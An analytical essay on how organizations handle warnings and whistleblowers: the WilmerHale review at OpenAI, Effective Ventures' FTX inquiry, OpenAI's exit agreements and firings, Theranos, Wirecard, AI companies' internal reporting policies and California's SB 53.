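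A fuller written account of WilmerHale's inquiry may not exist. Farrow and Marantz reported in *The New Yorker* that the firm gave only oral briefings and produced no written report, and that some of their sources thought the inquiry's scope was narrow. In an interview with The Verge, *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman's 'unconstrained' relationship with the truth*, Farrow said that legal experts found the lack of a written report extraordinary and that it shocked many people at OpenAI. He contrasted it with the hundreds of pages published about Enron.

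OpenAI described the scope differently in its 2024 statement. It said the committee gave WilmerHale the resources and authority for a comprehensive review, and that the firm considered problems it had found itself as well as those raised with the old board. Taylor and Summers later wrote that Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who fired Altman, had given the review "ample input". If so, WilmerHale heard from both sides, which Vinson & Elkins barely did. But none of this explains why the findings were not put in writing.

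Outsiders also can't tell whether WilmerHale filled the gaps in Sutskever's memo, for example by asking Jason Kwon what the legal team had said about a safety review, or asking Brad Lightcap how he knew why Altman had left Y Combinator. A list of the allegations with a finding on each would have answered many of the questions that came up two years later in Elon Musk's lawsuit, where lawyers for the two sides chose what to ask.

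### What Effective Ventures asked about FTX

Soon after FTX collapsed in November 2022, CEA's parent organization, Effective Ventures, hired the law firm Mintz to investigate its relationship with Sam Bankman-Fried's companies. Jason Halperin, who led the inquiry, had spent 11 years as a prosecutor in the office that later convicted Bankman-Fried. His team interviewed dozens of people and finished in September 2023.

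Three months later, Effective Ventures' *EV updates* reported that Mintz had found no evidence that anyone at the charity knew about the fraud. Halperin (2023) confirmed this the next day and noted that three of Bankman-Fried's associates, who had pleaded guilty, testified at the trial that only they and Bankman-Fried had known. Their testimony is useful support because it came from outside the inquiry.

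The finding is credible, but it concerned a question on which there was little disagreement. People in effective altruism mainly disagreed about whether its leaders had ignored signs that Bankman-Fried was dishonest, and Effective Ventures published no finding on that. Rebecca Kagan, who had resigned from the board of its US arm over the handling of FTX, described the inquiry as narrow and mainly concerned with the charity's legal exposure. She called for an outside investigation with public results. Halperin described the inquiry's subject more broadly, as the relationship between Effective Ventures and FTX. Without seeing the instructions given to Mintz, outsiders can't tell whether the firm never asked about the warnings or asked and kept the answers private.

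In *We need an independent investigation into how EA leadership has handled SBF*, a pseudonymous critic, AnonymousEAForumAccount (2024), listed unanswered questions. One was about a July 2022 message in a private Slack group for the movement's leaders. According to *The New Yorker*, the message, sent four months before the collapse, said that a government official was investigating Bankman-Fried for a crime. A member of the group said there was surprisingly little response. William MacAskill said he didn't recall seeing the message, and the critic found no leader who had publicly explained what anyone did about it. Another question was whether CEA had itself investigated Bankman-Fried in 2018 or 2019, as press reports suggested. The critic nevertheless thought it extremely unlikely that any leader knew about the fraud or should have foreseen it.

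Some people in the movement saw little point in a wider inquiry. Some argued that rumors are a poor way to detect fraud, so the movement should build financial controls rather than study how its leaders had handled rumors in 2018. Others replied that a detailed account of the failure would help them choose better controls and persuade people to adopt them. The second view is stronger where the warnings came from people who had worked under Bankman-Fried and seen his conduct themselves, because firsthand accounts are more than rumors.

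One person involved in the response said that lawyers were advising people not to discuss FTX, and that old confidentiality agreements covered some of the relevant meetings. The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, was conducting its own inquiry into Effective Ventures' UK arm, and an employee of CEA worried that frank public criticism might lead the regulator to take drastic action.

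The Charity Commission found that the trustees of Effective Ventures Foundation UK had acted properly to protect the charity's money, and it published a full report. *The Charity Commission has concluded its inquiry into Effective Ventures Foundation UK* says the inquiry covered risks to the charity's assets, the trustees' legal duties and the charity's governance, which are separate from the question of who heard which warnings. In October 2024 the head of Effective Ventures' US arm published *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures*, which focused on the organization's own actions and did not attempt a full account of the lessons from FTX.

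### The three inquiries compared

| Choice | Enron (Vinson & Elkins) | OpenAI (WilmerHale) | Effective Ventures (Mintz) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who hired the firm | The chairman and general counsel | Two directors who joined after the firing | The organization under investigation |
| What it could ask | Whether new facts justified a fuller inquiry, leaving aside Andersen's accounting advice | The firing and related management problems, though some sources thought the scope narrow | The relationship with FTX, though Kagan thought the inquiry mainly concerned legal exposure |
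| Whom it interviewed | Eight officers, two auditors and Watkins, but no former staff | Dozens of people, including former directors | Dozens of people who knew about the relationship |
| Whether it wrote a report | Yes, a letter | Reportedly not | None has appeared |
| Who learned the findings | Lay, Derrick, the audit committee, Andersen and Watkins, and later the public | The committee in briefings, and the public in a summary | Effective Ventures, and the public in a brief statement |

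The public can judge Vinson & Elkins' inquiry more accurately than WilmerHale's or Mintz's, because Vinson & Elkins set out its restrictions and reasoning in a letter that became public. WilmerHale and Mintz talked to far more people, though, and may have done much better work.

### The case for keeping findings private

Witnesses may say more if they know their words won't be published. One reason Effective Ventures gave for withholding further details was that they could expose information from people who had not agreed to publication. At OpenAI, even an anonymous account might have identified Mira Murati as a source.

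Effective Ventures also cited legal privilege, which lets a client keep confidential communications with its lawyers out of court. A client that publishes part of its lawyers' findings may lose this protection for related material. This matters to an organization that expects lawsuits, because an opponent could use a written list of its mistakes. Effective Ventures faced claims from FTX's bankruptcy estate during the inquiry, and eventually repaid the estate $26.8 million, everything it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. After the settlement, privilege was a weaker reason not to publish, though Effective Ventures could still fear other claims.

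Legal privilege mainly protects the organization and may do nothing for witnesses or the people who gave the original warning. An organization that refuses to publish findings on legal grounds may be acting prudently, but its refusal isn't evidence of concern for witnesses.

The person accused also has an interest in confidentiality. An investigator may hear many false allegations, and people tend to remember a published accusation even after someone disproves it. But vague findings can also hurt an innocent person. If WilmerHale found that Altman had told the truth about the safety reviews, he couldn't cite the firm's published summary to support that.

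### The case for a written finding

An organization can put findings in a written report without publishing it. Even a confidential report helps, because after an oral briefing, later directors have to rely on what others remember. OpenAI elected three new directors on the day it announced WilmerHale's findings. If one of them receives a similar complaint about Altman in five years, after Taylor and Summers have left, there may be no record of what witnesses said in 2024, and the board may have to start over, as the SEC did with Madoff.

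Publishing findings also exposes bad inquiries. Powers and colleagues could see whom the first Enron investigators had interviewed and what they had left out, so they could explain why that investigation failed. An investigator who expects outsiders to read a report has more reason to follow up an awkward answer, such as Fastow's admission that LJM had recovered its investment.

An organization can make parts of an investigation public and still protect most of what needs to stay confidential. It can say who chose the investigator and publish the investigator's instructions. It can also list the main allegations and state whether the evidence supported, contradicted or failed to resolve each one. The directors can keep the full report, with names and quotations, for themselves. Investigators can ask witnesses at the start what they would allow in a public version, which is much easier than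 seeking permission from dozens of people a year later.

Where only two or three people could have known about an incident, as at Nonlinear, the organization can leave the finding out of the public version, as long as it says that it has left something out. Some legal risk remains, because a court may order the organization to hand over the full report. Writing nothing down avoids that risk but gives up the organization's best evidence that it took the warning seriously.

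## Retaliation, exit contracts and legal threats

An organization that would rather not answer a warning can punish the person who gave it, pay people to keep quiet, or attack whoever repeats it. Punishment can also deter colleagues from speaking. The engineer in the earlier example expected a $50,000 benefit from speaking, would lose $700,000 if dismissed, and would pay $30,000 to avoid the unpleasantness. If the engineer puts the chance of dismissal at 2 percent, the expected cost is $44,000, so the engineer speaks. If a colleague complains and then loses their job, the engineer might raise that estimate to 10 percent, which brings the expected cost to $100,000, and stay silent. Others who reason the same way will do the same, even if the company had a good reason for the dismissal that they never heard.

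Paying departing employees to stay silent misleads onlookers more than it frightens them, because they may assume that former colleagues who stay silent have no concerns. Attacking a journalist or analyst discourages people who might have passed on later warnings.

### What people leaving OpenAI had to sign

OpenAI paid its staff partly in units, a form of equity that vested over time. Employees tended to think of vested units as theirs, like salary they had already received. But a letter that OpenAI (2024) sent to a departing employee required anyone with vested units to sign a release within 60 days to keep them. The release offered nothing else in return. These were its main terms:

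| Term | What the signer accepted |
|---|---|
| Non-disparagement | No disparaging statements to any third party in a way calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation |
| Non-interference | No interference in OpenAI's relations with current or prospective employees, suppliers or investors |
| Secrecy | No disclosure of the terms, except to a lawyer, tax adviser, accountant or close family |
| Waiver | No claims against OpenAI over past conduct, including claims about whistleblowing or retaliation, as far as the law allowed |
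| Penalty | If OpenAI proved a breach, it could take back the units and recover its legal costs |
| Exception | The signer could still give information to state and federal agencies |

These terms covered private warnings as well as public criticism. A former employee who advised a friend not to join a badly run team, or told an investor about a skipped safety review, might have broken two of them. A court might have refused to enforce some of the terms, but few people would risk their savings to find out. The exception for reports to agencies helped less than it seems to, because much of what worries AI researchers is legal and no agency could have acted on it.

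Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, resigned from OpenAI in 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence (AGI). He refused to sign the company's exit agreement, although he stood to lose equity that TIME put at about $2 million and that he roughly estimated at 85 percent of his family's wealth. Refusing did not leave him completely free to speak, because he was still bound by the confidentiality terms he had accepted when he joined.

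*ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024) made the exit terms public in May 2024. The ban on criticism had no end date, and even admitting that the agreement existed would violate the agreement. OpenAI replied that it had never canceled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. That may well be true, but the threat of losing equity can deter criticism without being carried out. For someone with $2 million in units, even a 5 percent chance of losing them is an expected loss of $100,000.

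Five days after publishing Piper's article, Vox published a report based on hundreds of pages of leaked documents. In two cases OpenAI had given people seven days to sign, although the letter allowed 60. When one of them asked for two more weeks, a company representative warned that not signing "could impact your equity". Most people signed. One person who hired a lawyer instead of signing received new paperwork, which said that anyone who didn't sign could not take part in future sales of units. Because OpenAI was a private company, its staff could normally sell only when it arranged a sale, so being excluded from sales would have made the units nearly worthless to their owner without canceling them.

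Sam Altman apologized and said he hadn't known about the provision on canceling equity. Jason Kwon, by then OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier. But Kwon had signed the separation letter, and Altman had signed the holding company's incorporation documents in April 2023, which gave the company broad power to cancel vested equity or block its sale. Executives do sign long legal documents without reading every clause, so Altman's signature doesn't prove he was lying, but it does make him responsible for the terms. Employees under him were using the threat that spring.

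OpenAI then removed non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and wrote to former employees to release them from the clauses they had signed. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), the message promised that OpenAI would not cancel vested units whether or not the person had signed, which protected people like Kokotajlo. The release didn't cover mutual agreements, in which OpenAI had also promised not to criticize the employee. Senior people are more likely to negotiate such terms, so the exception may have kept some of the people who knew the leaders best from speaking. When Vox published its second report, OpenAI had not promised to let everyone sell their units regardless of what they signed or said. But a spokesperson said former employees had always been able to sell at the same price and that this was not expected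 to change.

The secrecy also deprived outsiders of evidence. If ten people who have seen a serious problem leave a company, and each has a 30 percent chance of mentioning it when free to speak, the chance that all ten stay silent is about 3 percent (0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.03). Silence from ten such people who are free to speak would therefore be good evidence that there was no problem. If all ten have signed a secret agreement to say nothing, their silence is no evidence, but anyone who doesn't know about the agreement will still find it reassuring.

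Much less is known about the terms at other AI companies, partly because similar agreements may forbid people to mention them. In mid-2024 Oliver Habryka wrote on LessWrong, citing private information, that Anthropic had asked some employees to sign secret non-disparagement agreements. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that the company had never tied such terms to vested equity, but had routinely put them in severance agreements and some contracts outside the United States. He said Anthropic was removing them, that anyone who had signed could say so, and that it would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns. A severance agreement at least offers money that the employee hasn't already earned, but the terms were similar enough that the silence of former Anthropic staff couldn't be taken as approval either.

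### Fired after a memo to the directors

In April 2024 Woo and Palazzolo reported in The Information that OpenAI had fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner worked on the superalignment team and was an ally of Ilya Sutskever. Izmailov had also spent time on safety work.

Aschenbrenner gave his account in June, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. In 2023 he had written a memo arguing that OpenAI's defenses against foreign spies were far too weak, and shared it with colleagues and a few leaders, who mostly called it helpful. After what he described as a major security incident, he sent it to a couple of directors. He says the directors then pressed management about security, management was angry, and human resources gave him an official warning for going to the board. By his account, someone there also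 told him it was racist to worry about spying by the Chinese Communist Party.

According to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a reprint of a *New York Times* report, a hacker broke into an internal OpenAI forum and took details about the design of the company's technology. Executives told staff in April 2023 but not the public or the police, because the hacker had taken no customer data and seemed to be a private individual.

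The alleged leak was a document about preparing for AGI, which Aschenbrenner had shared with three outside researchers for comments. He says this was common at the time and that he had removed a sensitive detail. When he asked what was confidential, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* notes that OpenAI had already published its aim of solving alignment within four years. That makes the line look harmless, although an internal planning date can be more sensitive than a public research goal. Aschenbrenner says OpenAI also objected to his discussing policy with outsiders and accused him of being unforthcoming because he couldn't at first remember who had received the document.

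OpenAI told the *Times* that it appreciated the concerns Aschenbrenner had raised and that "this did not lead to his separation". But Aschenbrenner says that when the company fired him, it told him the leak alone would have led to a warning, and that he was losing his job because he already had one for the memo. Both statements could be defensible if OpenAI was distinguishing between his concerns and the way he raised them. That distinction would hardly matter to other employees, who will stop telling directors about security problems if doing so leads to a formal warning.

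Nearly all the details come from Aschenbrenner, who had an obvious interest in looking like a victim. But he admitted that he had been undiplomatic and had probably annoyed people, and he turned down close to $1 million in equity rather than sign the agreement required to get it. The refusal suggests that he cared about being able to give his account, though it doesn't show that the account is accurate. A copy of the human resources warning would settle much of the dispute.

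### Fired after opposing a product

Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI's vice president of product policy, opposed the company's plan to let ChatGPT produce erotica for adults, which Altman had announced in October 2025. OpenAI fired Beiermeister in early January 2026, after a leave of absence. According to The Currency, which carried the opening of a *Wall Street Journal* report, OpenAI told her the reason was sexual discrimination against a male colleague. Beiermeister called the allegation "absolutely false". OpenAI said she had made valuable contributions and, as TechSpot reported, that her dismissal was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

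Outsiders have even less information here than in Aschenbrenner's case. It would help to know whether the colleague complained before or after Beiermeister objected to the product, who investigated, and what happened to other managers facing similar complaints. The colleague had also raised a concern, and if opposing a product protected an executive from complaints by other staff, the company would be silencing those staff instead.

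### Why retaliation is hard to prove

An employer rarely writes down that it dismissed someone for complaining, and it usually has another reason available. Suppose 60 of a company's 100 employees have shared a document they shouldn't have. The company searches the files of five people who complained about safety, finds that three of them did this, and dismisses those three. The reason it gives is true in each case, but 57 other people did the same thing and kept their jobs. The dismissals are unfair because the company searched only the files of people who had complained. Aschenbrenner says OpenAI went through all his digital records before finding the document.

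To prove retaliation, a dismissed employee would need to know how the company treated the other 57, and only the company has those records. Even a good comparison may not settle the matter, because an employer can have several motives at once. A manager may believe that someone leaked a document and also welcome an excuse to dismiss them. Izmailov's dismissal could suggest that OpenAI was enforcing its rules consistently, or that it was scrutinizing people connected to the safety team.

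Some employees who raise concerns deserve to lose their jobs. A person who expects to be dismissed for poor work may raise a concern in the hope of protection. If onlookers treat every dismissal of a critic as retaliation, they will accuse some managers unfairly and frighten colleagues more than the facts justify. An employer can reduce both problems by having someone outside the chain of command approve the dismissal of anyone who recently raised a concern, and by checking how it has treated other employees for similar breaches.

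### Remarks about Mira Murati's reputation

A threat to someone's reputation can be even harder to prove, because it may sound like friendly advice. Mira Murati had supplied much of the material against Altman in 2023. According to a person with knowledge of the conversation, cited in Farrow and Marantz's *New Yorker* profile, Altman told her while she was interim chief executive that his allies were "going all out" and digging up damaging information about her and others who had turned on him. Altman doesn't recall the exchange.

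After Murati left OpenAI in 2024 and began building her own AI company, she got a call from Josh Kushner, whose firm Thrive had invested in OpenAI. Kushner reportedly praised her leadership, then said he was "concerned about" her "reputation" and that former colleagues saw her as an "enemy". Farrow and Marantz write that this seemed to be a veiled threat. A representative for Kushner said the account didn't "convey full context", and Altman said he was unaware of the call.

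Neither remark, as reported, contains a demand. Altman might have been passing on news about supporters he didn't control, and Kushner might have been offering sincere advice. But a founder needs investors, and someone in Murati's position could reasonably worry about what an influential investor might tell others. She later gave damaging testimony about Altman, but a less prominent employee who heard the same words might not have done so.

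Critics outside OpenAI have complained that the company used subpoenas to pressure them. In 2025 Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the nonprofit Encode who had helped write a California AI bill, received a subpoena from OpenAI at home. It demanded all his private communications about the bill. OpenAI was looking for evidence that Elon Musk secretly funded its critics, which Calvin denied. The company described its subpoenas as part of the normal legal process. Whatever their purpose, the subpoenas gave anyone who had written to these critics in confidence reason to fear that OpenAI's lawyers would read the messages.

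### Theranos

Tyler Shultz had better access to Theranos's leaders than almost any other junior employee, because his grandfather George Shultz was a director. Theranos claimed to run many medical tests on a few drops of blood from a finger. Soon after joining in 2013, Tyler saw colleagues throw out inconvenient results when measuring its devices' accuracy, and saw the devices fail quality checks. He raised this with Elizabeth Holmes, the founder, and in April 2014 sent her a detailed email. Ramesh Balwani, the chief operating officer, replied by belittling him and his grasp of statistics, and Tyler resigned.

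Tyler's grandfather, George Shultz, didn't believe him. Shultz was in his nineties, had no training in laboratory science and admired Holmes. The company assured him that Tyler was mistaken, and he relied on the people under suspicion to explain the evidence against them, as directors often do. The family tie that got Tyler a hearing also gave Holmes a way to put pressure on him. On the day Tyler resigned, she phoned Shultz to complain, and Tyler's mother then called Tyler and begged him to stop.

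In 2015 Tyler became a confidential source for the *Wall Street Journal* reporter John Carreyrou. Theranos suspected him and contacted his grandfather, who invited Tyler to his house. Tyler had asked to speak without lawyers, but two of the company's lawyers were waiting upstairs. They came down with a temporary restraining order and a notice to appear in court, and pressed him to name the reporter's other sources. Over the following months he refused to sign the statements they wanted. Private investigators followed him, and his parents spent more than $400,000 on legal fees, even though Theranos never sued him.

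Erika Cheung, who had worked in Theranos's laboratory, had also spoken to George Shultz, without success. In the summer of 2015 a stranger waited outside her new workplace to hand her a letter from a Theranos lawyer threatening to sue. The letter was addressed to a place where she was staying temporarily. Almost nobody knew she was there, so she concluded that someone had been following her.

In September she wrote to the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, the federal agency that oversees medical laboratories, and described the failed quality checks and other practices she had seen herself. Inspectors visited the laboratory that month and returned in November. In January 2016 the agency announced that problems there posed "immediate jeopardy to patient health and safety", and in July it imposed penalties including a two-year ban on Holmes owning or running a laboratory.

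The inspectors could walk in and read the laboratory's records, so they didn't have to decide whether to trust Cheung or Holmes. They also had no friendship with Holmes and no stake in the company. George Shultz and the other directors could have sent an independent expert to read the records a year and a half earlier. Cheung's letter was not the only cause of what followed, since Carreyrou's first article appeared in October 2015 and put Theranos under heavy public pressure. But the company's threats had not stopped Cheung from writing the letter, and may have helped persuade her to write it.

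### Wirecard and the German regulator

In the case of Wirecard, a payments company, the regulator acted against the people who repeated an insider's warning. Pav Gill, a lawyer in the company's Singapore office, heard from colleagues in 2018 that finance staff there were faking contracts. He brought in an outside law firm, whose early findings supported the suspicion. Executives at the German headquarters then took control of the inquiry, and Gill left under pressure. His mother contacted journalists, and Gill gave documents to the *Financial Times*.

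The *Financial Times* began publishing its findings about Wirecard on January 30, 2019, and the company's share price fell sharply. On February 18 BaFin, Germany's financial regulator, banned investors for two months from placing new bets against Wirecard's shares or increasing existing ones. BaFin had never before imposed such a ban to protect a single company. In April it filed a criminal complaint with Munich prosecutors against several short sellers and two of the newspaper's journalists, Dan McCrum and Stefania Palma, on suspicion of market manipulation.

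BaFin had some grounds to suspect that traders were spreading false rumors to profit from a fall in Wirecard's share price, which is a crime. Traders had bet against the company shortly before critical articles appeared. Short sellers had also targeted it in 2008 and 2016, and prosecutors had pursued some of the people involved. But if traders are equally likely to hear in advance about a true article and a false one, their well-timed bets shouldn't change anyone's estimate of whether the article is true.

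Wirecard also influenced what officials believed. It told Munich prosecutors that it was the target of an extortion plot involving short sellers and the press. The prosecutors passed this claim to BaFin, which treated the alleged plot as a serious threat to the market, and the claim became part of the case for protecting Wirecard.

Germany's division of supervision made the mistake easier. BaFin policed share trading directly, but it classed Wirecard as a technology company and supervised only the bank it owned. A private panel with very few staff had first responsibility for checking the group's accounts, and BaFin asked it to look into them in February 2019. BaFin could therefore act against the short sellers within days, while the panel would take longer to check whether their claims were true. National pride probably mattered too. Wirecard had joined the DAX, the index of Germany's largest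 listed companies, in 2018, and many Germans saw it as a rare home-grown technology success. Some BaFin employees traded Wirecard shares.

Many investors took the ban as a sign that the allegations were false, and some bought more shares. Journalists elsewhere could see that reporting on Wirecard might lead to a criminal investigation. The *Financial Times* could afford to hire an outside law firm, which found no evidence that the newspaper's reporters had colluded with short sellers, and the newspaper kept publishing. A freelance journalist or a small research firm might have given up.

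BaFin could have investigated suspicious trades without a ban, and pressed just as hard for confirmation that Wirecard's money existed. In June 2020, two banks in the Philippines told Wirecard's auditor, EY, that documents showing Wirecard's money in accounts with them were false. The missing sum was €1.9 billion, about a quarter of the company's balance sheet. Wirecard filed for insolvency within days. The prosecutors dropped their investigation of McCrum and Palma that September, and BaFin's president lost his job the following January.

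## Internal reporting channels at AI companies and what the law requires

When Pav Gill looked into suspected fake contracts at Wirecard, executives at headquarters took control of the inquiry. A good internal reporting channel makes that harder, because the company decides in advance who receives a report, who investigates it and when directors learn of it. The law can require companies to have a channel, and it can make a report a protected disclosure, which means the employer may not punish the person who made it. Both the channels at AI companies and the laws about them are recent.

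### How a report moves through OpenAI

OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy, revised in January 2026, covers employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company (OpenAI, 2026). Former employees appear only in an appendix for the European Union, so the policy may not cover people elsewhere who raise concerns after leaving.

Suppose an engineer believes that colleagues released a model without a required safety test. OpenAI prefers people to raise safety questions in ordinary discussion. If that feels uncomfortable or gets nowhere, the engineer can go to the compliance team, either openly or through the Integrity Line, a system for anonymous reports that OpenAI introduced in April 2024. What happens next depends on whether the company treats the report as misconduct or as an "AI safety concern":

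| Step | Misconduct | AI safety concern |
|---|---|---|
| First reply | OpenAI aims for two business days | No deadline |
| Who handles it | An investigation team, after a check for conflicts of interest | Compliance staff, with experts on the subject |
| What they ask | Whether someone broke the law or a company policy | Whether the right people decided, with enough information |
| News for the reporter | An update within 30 days, barring special circumstances | A message when the review ends |
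| When directors hear | OpenAI may tell the board's Audit Committee if the allegation is serious | Compliance may take it to the board's Safety and Security Committee |

A report about the skipped test could fall into either category. If colleagues skipped it on purpose, they committed misconduct, and OpenAI should investigate. If they misread the rules, OpenAI may review the report as a safety concern, which it does not consider a formal investigation. The engineer usually can't know which happened without an investigation. OpenAI doesn't explain who chooses the category or how the engineer could object.

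The lighter process makes sense because researchers often disagree about whether a model is safe enough, and a company can't investigate someone for misconduct after every argument. But if a senior leader knew about the missing test and released the model anyway, the reviewers could conclude that the right person had made the decision and close the matter.

The engineer has no right to reach the directors in either case. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) found no appeal process and no direct route to a board committee for someone who disagrees with the outcome. After a misconduct investigation, the investigator agrees on the outcome with "the appropriate manager". If the report is about the chief executive, the board should take that manager's role, but OpenAI doesn't say so explicitly.

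OpenAI's policy forbids retaliation, including subtle forms such as isolating someone, which AI staff have said they fear. But it exempts "performance management", which a company could use as a pretext for retaliation. AIWI adds that US technology companies normally reserve the right to dismiss staff at will, so a court might not enforce the ban.

The company also promises that it can't use the Integrity Line's metadata to identify an anonymous reporter. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024), the previous version, went further and prohibited staff from trying to identify the reporter. The main text of the new version has no such ban. Even without metadata, a report's contents can identify its author if only a few people knew the facts.

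AIWI still considers the policy the most comprehensive that any frontier developer has published. It found that the policy significantly or partly addressed 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations on the old one.

### What the other companies have published

Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* describes three channels for safety concerns: an emergency system for harmful uses of its products, a forum for suggesting improvements, and an anonymous channel for suspected violations of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. Anthropic has also published a policy on reporting such violations. AIWI points out that Anthropic had not made public its policies on other kinds of misconduct. An employee who thought an executive was misleading investors would learn little from the published policy.

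In response to the Future of Life Institute's questionnaire *Whistleblowing policies* (2025), Google pointed to its public code of conduct and several internal policies. In an earlier round, the institute's *Survey Responses* (2025), xAI said its policy was not public because it applied only to xAI employees. This is a weak reason, since people deciding whether to work there would want to read it too. AIWI reported that, as of January 2026, xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not published their whistleblowing policies.

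None of these companies had published results either, according to AIWI's *AI Companies*, a page of its campaign for greater openness, so outsiders don't know how many reports the companies receive, how many they confirm, or how many of the people who made them still work there. Such figures would help an employee judge whether speaking up is futile. AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies in which 54 percent did release statistics on whistleblowing cases.

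Even learning about a channel can be risky. One former insider told AIWI that managers would automatically find out if an employee took part in training on internal whistleblowing. This is a single account. A company could easily avoid the problem by training everyone.

### Whether channels work

The best evidence on internal channels comes from ordinary companies. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch analyzed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 publicly traded US companies, using records from a firm that runs hotlines. Companies with more reports had fewer government fines and major lawsuits, and the amounts involved were smaller.

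Stubben and Welch described an earlier version of the research in *Harvard Business Review* in 2018. They found that companies whose use of the system was one standard deviation higher, a large but not extreme difference, had 6.9 percent fewer pending lawsuits and paid 20.4 percent less in settlements over three years.

The number of reports a company receives depends on both how many problems it has and how willing its staff are to report them. Suppose one company has 20 problems and its staff report 80 percent of them. It receives 16 reports, and 4 problems stay hidden. A second company has 10 problems, but its staff report only 20 percent, so it receives 2 reports and 8 problems stay hidden. Judged by the number of reports, the second company looks much healthier, but it has twice as many hidden problems that could grow into lawsuits.

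The study doesn't prove that reports prevent lawsuits. Well-run companies may both encourage staff to speak up and treat customers and employees better, and so would have fewer lawsuits even if nobody used the hotline. Every company in the sample had a hotline, so the study compares heavy and light use and can't show what happens when a company installs one. Lawsuits also don't measure the harm that AI researchers worry about most, which may not have happened yet.

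AIWI also cites an EQS survey in which a third of companies that had lost money through misconduct found more than 80 percent of the loss through their reporting channels. EQS sells reporting systems, and companies can't count losses they never discovered, so this figure deserves less weight.

Some advocates tell employees to avoid internal channels. The National Whistleblower Center, a US advocacy group, warns that a company's lawyers must serve the company and needn't pass a complaint to the government. AIWI cites research finding that people who had reported internally brought over 90 percent of the retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. However, if about 90 percent of whistleblowers report internally first, they would bring about 90 percent of the cases even if internal reporting were no more dangerous than reporting outside the company.

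The advice makes most sense for someone who has evidence of a crime and an agency to take it to. But when a researcher thinks a lawful release is reckless, the company may be the only one with the power to stop it. That researcher needs a working internal channel, though it would still be sensible to consult an independent lawyer before using it.

### What California requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025), in force since January 2026, is the first US state law to require AI companies to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The requirement applies only to large frontier developers, which have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million.

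Few companies clearly met these tests at first. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers in January 2026, and only OpenAI as a large frontier developer. Companies don't always disclose how much computing power they use, so employees at other companies may not know whether the law covers their employer.

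The law gives its special protections to "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These incidents include death or injury caused by loss of control over a model, and harmful theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). LawAI notes that a court could read this definition broadly enough to include everyone who works on information security, or narrowly enough to include only part of a safety team. The definition probably excludes contractors, although AI companies often hire them to test models.

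A covered employee can report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety, but only if it results from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also cause the harm in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or by escaping its developer's or user's control. LawAI points out that a cyberattack directed by a human doesn't qualify, however large it is.

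Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, argues that employees would have to show more than a good-faith belief in a catastrophic risk. LawAI is less worried about the standard of proof because the law requires only "reasonable cause to believe", a familiar test that favors whistleblowers. LawAI's reading fits the text better. The employee needs reasonable grounds to expect a catastrophe, not proof that it would happen, though harm on that scale is hard to estimate for a new technology.

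Employees can also report violations of SB 53, which may matter more in practice. The law requires a large frontier developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. If the company promises a test in its framework and then skips it, it has broken the law. The OpenAI employee who alerted Tasha McCauley to the release in India may have had no violation to report, but under SB 53 an employee in a similar position might have one. An older California law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects any employee, not just covered employees, who reports a violation of law to the government or to a suitable person inside the company.

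Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* (2025) reproduces the whistleblower section that sets out how the anonymous channel must work. The company must update the person who made the report every month on the status of the investigation and what the company has done in response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors. If a report accuses one of them of wrongdoing, the company doesn't have to share it with that person.

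The quarterly rule improves on OpenAI's policy, which lets staff decide which reports directors see, but it is slow. A report arriving at a random time would wait about six and a half weeks on average for the next update, and a company can release a model in less time than that.

The exception for accused leaders also offers limited protection, because it removes the duty to show them the report but doesn't forbid anyone to do so. If the chief executive is accused, the staff who prepare the update may still work under them, and SB 53 doesn't require an independent person to run the channel. The law also doesn't explicitly stop the company from trying to identify an anonymous reporter.

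AIWI noticed that OpenAI's policy doesn't include the monthly or quarterly updates. OpenAI must still provide them where the law applies, and it may already do so, but an employee who read only the policy wouldn't know to expect them.

In court, a dismissed employee only has to show that the report probably contributed to the dismissal. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. In the earlier example, a company dismissed three critics for sharing a document that 57 other people had shared without losing their jobs. If the critics showed that their complaints contributed to their dismissal, the company would have to explain why it treated them differently. A court can also order the company to stop retaliating before the case is over. If the employee wins, the court can make the company pay the employee's legal fees.

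The official fine for retaliation is much less of a threat. LawAI puts it at up to $10,000 per violation, or 0.002 percent of the revenue of the smallest company that counts as a large frontier developer. Fines for violating other parts of SB 53 can reach $1 million.

### Late changes to the bill

An analysis for the California Legislature dates one set of Assembly amendments to September 5, 2025. The governor signed the bill just over three weeks later. When an earlier committee considered the bill, Assembly staff warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions because other amendments had been published late the week before.

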